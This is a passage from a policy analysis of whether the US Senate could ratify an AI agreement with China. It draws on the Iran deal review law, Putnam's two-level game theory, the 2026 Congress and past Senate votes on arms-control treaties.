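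The letter did not stop the talks. Negotiators agreed on an outline less than a month later and on the full text in July. Corker's law passed the Senate in May by 98 to 1. Cotton voted no because he thought the deal should be a treaty. Obama signed the law once it was clear that Congress could override a veto. It gave Congress up to 60 days to review the deal and barred Obama from lifting the sanctions Congress had imposed during that time.

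Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty, but under Corker's law the same number could have saved the deal by upholding a veto. Obama didn't need to veto the resolution against the deal, because in September only 58 senators supported bringing it to a vote, two short of the 60 required. Four of the 58 were Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, who now leads the party in the Senate. The deal survived with 42 supporters, 25 fewer than a treaty would have needed.

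Trump withdrew from the Iran deal in May 2018, less than three years after that vote, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Cotton's letter had correctly described this weakness, and the Republicans who opposed the deal had helped create it, because their opposition kept Obama from seeking a treaty. A president who uses a review law for an AI agreement with China can get it past Congress with only minority support, but those supporters can do little to protect it afterwards.

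### How doubts about ratification affect the bargaining

A Chinese negotiator who doubts that the Senate will approve an agreement has good reason to hold back. If the agreement fails, any concession he has made will be the starting point for the next negotiation. If his government pauses a project or opens a data centre to inspectors while the Senate debates, it may get nothing in return. He may therefore ask for benefits before the vote, such as looser export controls on chips, which would lose the agreement more votes in Washington. Or he may settle for a political commitment, which neither side has to ratify.

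Robert Putnam argued in his theory of two-level games that a difficult legislature can also help its country's negotiator. A leader bargains with another government at one level and with people at home at the other. Putnam calls the agreements each side could get approved at home its win-set, and a deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

Suppose the two governments are arguing over how many inspections a year each must accept. Beijing would accept up to ten and the White House would settle for as few as four, so any number from four to ten would be acceptable to both. If the 67th senator insists on at least eight, the range shrinks to between eight and ten, and the American negotiator can truthfully say that seven would fail in the Senate. Any agreement would then give the United States more inspections than the White House's minimum. If that senator insists on at least 12,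 there is no agreement, although both governments wanted one.

There is evidence that needing Congress's approval can help American negotiators win concessions. In the 1970s they repeatedly warned Panama that a treaty handing over the Panama Canal had to satisfy 67 senators. Panama gave the United States a lasting right to defend the canal's neutrality, and the Senate approved the two treaties in 1978 with 68 votes each. In 2019, House Democrats held up the North American trade agreement and won better labour terms from Mexico.

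But the other government has to want the deal badly enough to make concessions. In July 1997 the Senate resolved by 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that set emissions limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, including China. The developing countries still refused to accept limits. Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year and never sent it to the Senate. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of case studies that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, found that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and that the tactic seldom worked well when they did.

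In AI talks, a hostile Senate would help the American negotiator most if Beijing feared an unrestrained American lead, as Chris McGuire hopes it will, and least if Beijing were content to wait. Under the theory, objections that no concession could satisfy have no bargaining value. A senator who demands eight inspections gives the negotiator something to ask for, but one who objects in principle demands nothing that Beijing could grant. Such a senator affects the terms only by making the vote depend on a more demanding colleague.

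Chinese officials may also misjudge Congress. In the early 1990s, members voted for trade bills that they expected the president to veto. Chinese officials might assume that angry speeches about AI mean as little as those votes did, and then be surprised when a treaty fails.

### The new Congress

Democrats will control both houses, and the party's best-known statements on AI favour talks. Two days after the election, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, called for "permanent, serious" dialogue with China (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). He said the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do. On election night, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology leaders who warn of human extinction while building bunkers for themselves, according to a photograph caption in *Ongoing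 AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026). Ossoff's remark shows that fear of AI has become an election theme, but that fear does not amount to support for a treaty.

The 17 senators who signed Van Hollen's letter are also far fewer than the 56 in the calculation above. Other senators may agree with them, but most have not said so. Richard Blumenthal said in May that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner.

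Several of the signers have opposed Trump's concessions to China. In late 2025, Van Hollen, Elizabeth Warren and Ben Ray Luján joined a protest against his decision to suspend export controls as part of a trade deal, according to the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden. An agreement limited to testing would avoid that dispute.

Democrats may also hesitate to give Trump a success. After the May summit, Van Hollen and nine other Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee said that dialogue with China was important but that Trump had failed to advance any objective that mattered to Americans (Office of Sen. Jeff Merkley, *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit*). After Democrats won the Senate in November, Schumer promised "legislative razor wire" against the president (CBS News, *2026 Senate midterm election results as Democrats win control*, 2026). But in 2019, House Democrats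 voted for Trump's trade agreement the day after they impeached him.

Republican votes are harder to find. No Republican signed either of the September letters, and at most two of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START will sit in the new Senate. The most obvious possible supporter is James Lankford of Oklahoma, who said in May that he wanted talks to lead to some kind of international agreement. Some conservatives outside Congress want a deal. Before Xi's September visit, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to secure a strong agreement that would end reckless competition. That argument might appeal to Republican voters who distrust technology companies, but so far few of their senators have taken it up.

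A modest law on testing and incident reports could therefore plausibly pass, since four Republicans might support a law that left American companies free to keep building. A treaty with the same content would need almost three times as many Republicans. Scher and colleagues' draft would probably fail under either rule, and it might also lose many Democrats.

### Whether a hawkish president could do better

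People often say that only Nixon could go to China. He had built his career on opposing communism, so few Americans suspected him of being soft on it when he visited Beijing in 1972. The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi formalized this argument in 1998. Voters cannot easily judge whether a concession is wise, but they infer that the facts must have persuaded a hawk who makes one, whereas they may think a dove would have made it regardless.

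In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that Americans did approve more of a conciliatory policy when a hawkish president adopted it. Senate votes on the main arms control treaties point roughly the same way:

| Treaty and year of vote | President whose administration signed it | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defences, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 |
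| SALT II, signed 1979 | Carter, Democrat | No vote |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1988 | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 |
| START I, 1992 | George H.W. Bush, Republican | 93–6 |
| START II, 1996 | George H.W. Bush, Republican | 87–4 |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | George H.W. Bush, Republican | 74–26 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | George W. Bush, Republican | 95–0 |
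| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 |

Party is only part of the explanation, because the treaties also differed in content. The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own and required little of either side. But the vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that party mattered. A Republican administration had signed the convention, yet all 26 votes against it came from Republicans after a Democratic president asked for their consent. A Republican president can also count on Democrats who favor arms control, while a Democratic president needs votes from people who distrust both him and the other country.

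Trump has some of Nixon's advantage. He made his name attacking China on trade, and Republican senators have seldom defied him in large numbers. If he told them that an AI agreement protected the American lead, 11 of them might well believe him or at least decide that opposing him was too risky. But he has also allowed chip sales to China and praised Xi warmly, so committed hawks might see an AI deal as one more concession. The near-unanimous committee vote for Brian Mast's chip bill shows that Republicans will sometimes break with him over China.

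The larger obstacle is that Trump opposes binding limits on AI. A Democratic successor might want them, but would probably be in a position close to Obama's, with few Republican votes available and large concessions needed to win each one. Even if Trump changed his mind, he would have little time. New START took more than eight months from signature to Senate vote. At that pace, a treaty he signed after about May 2028 would come to a vote under the next president.
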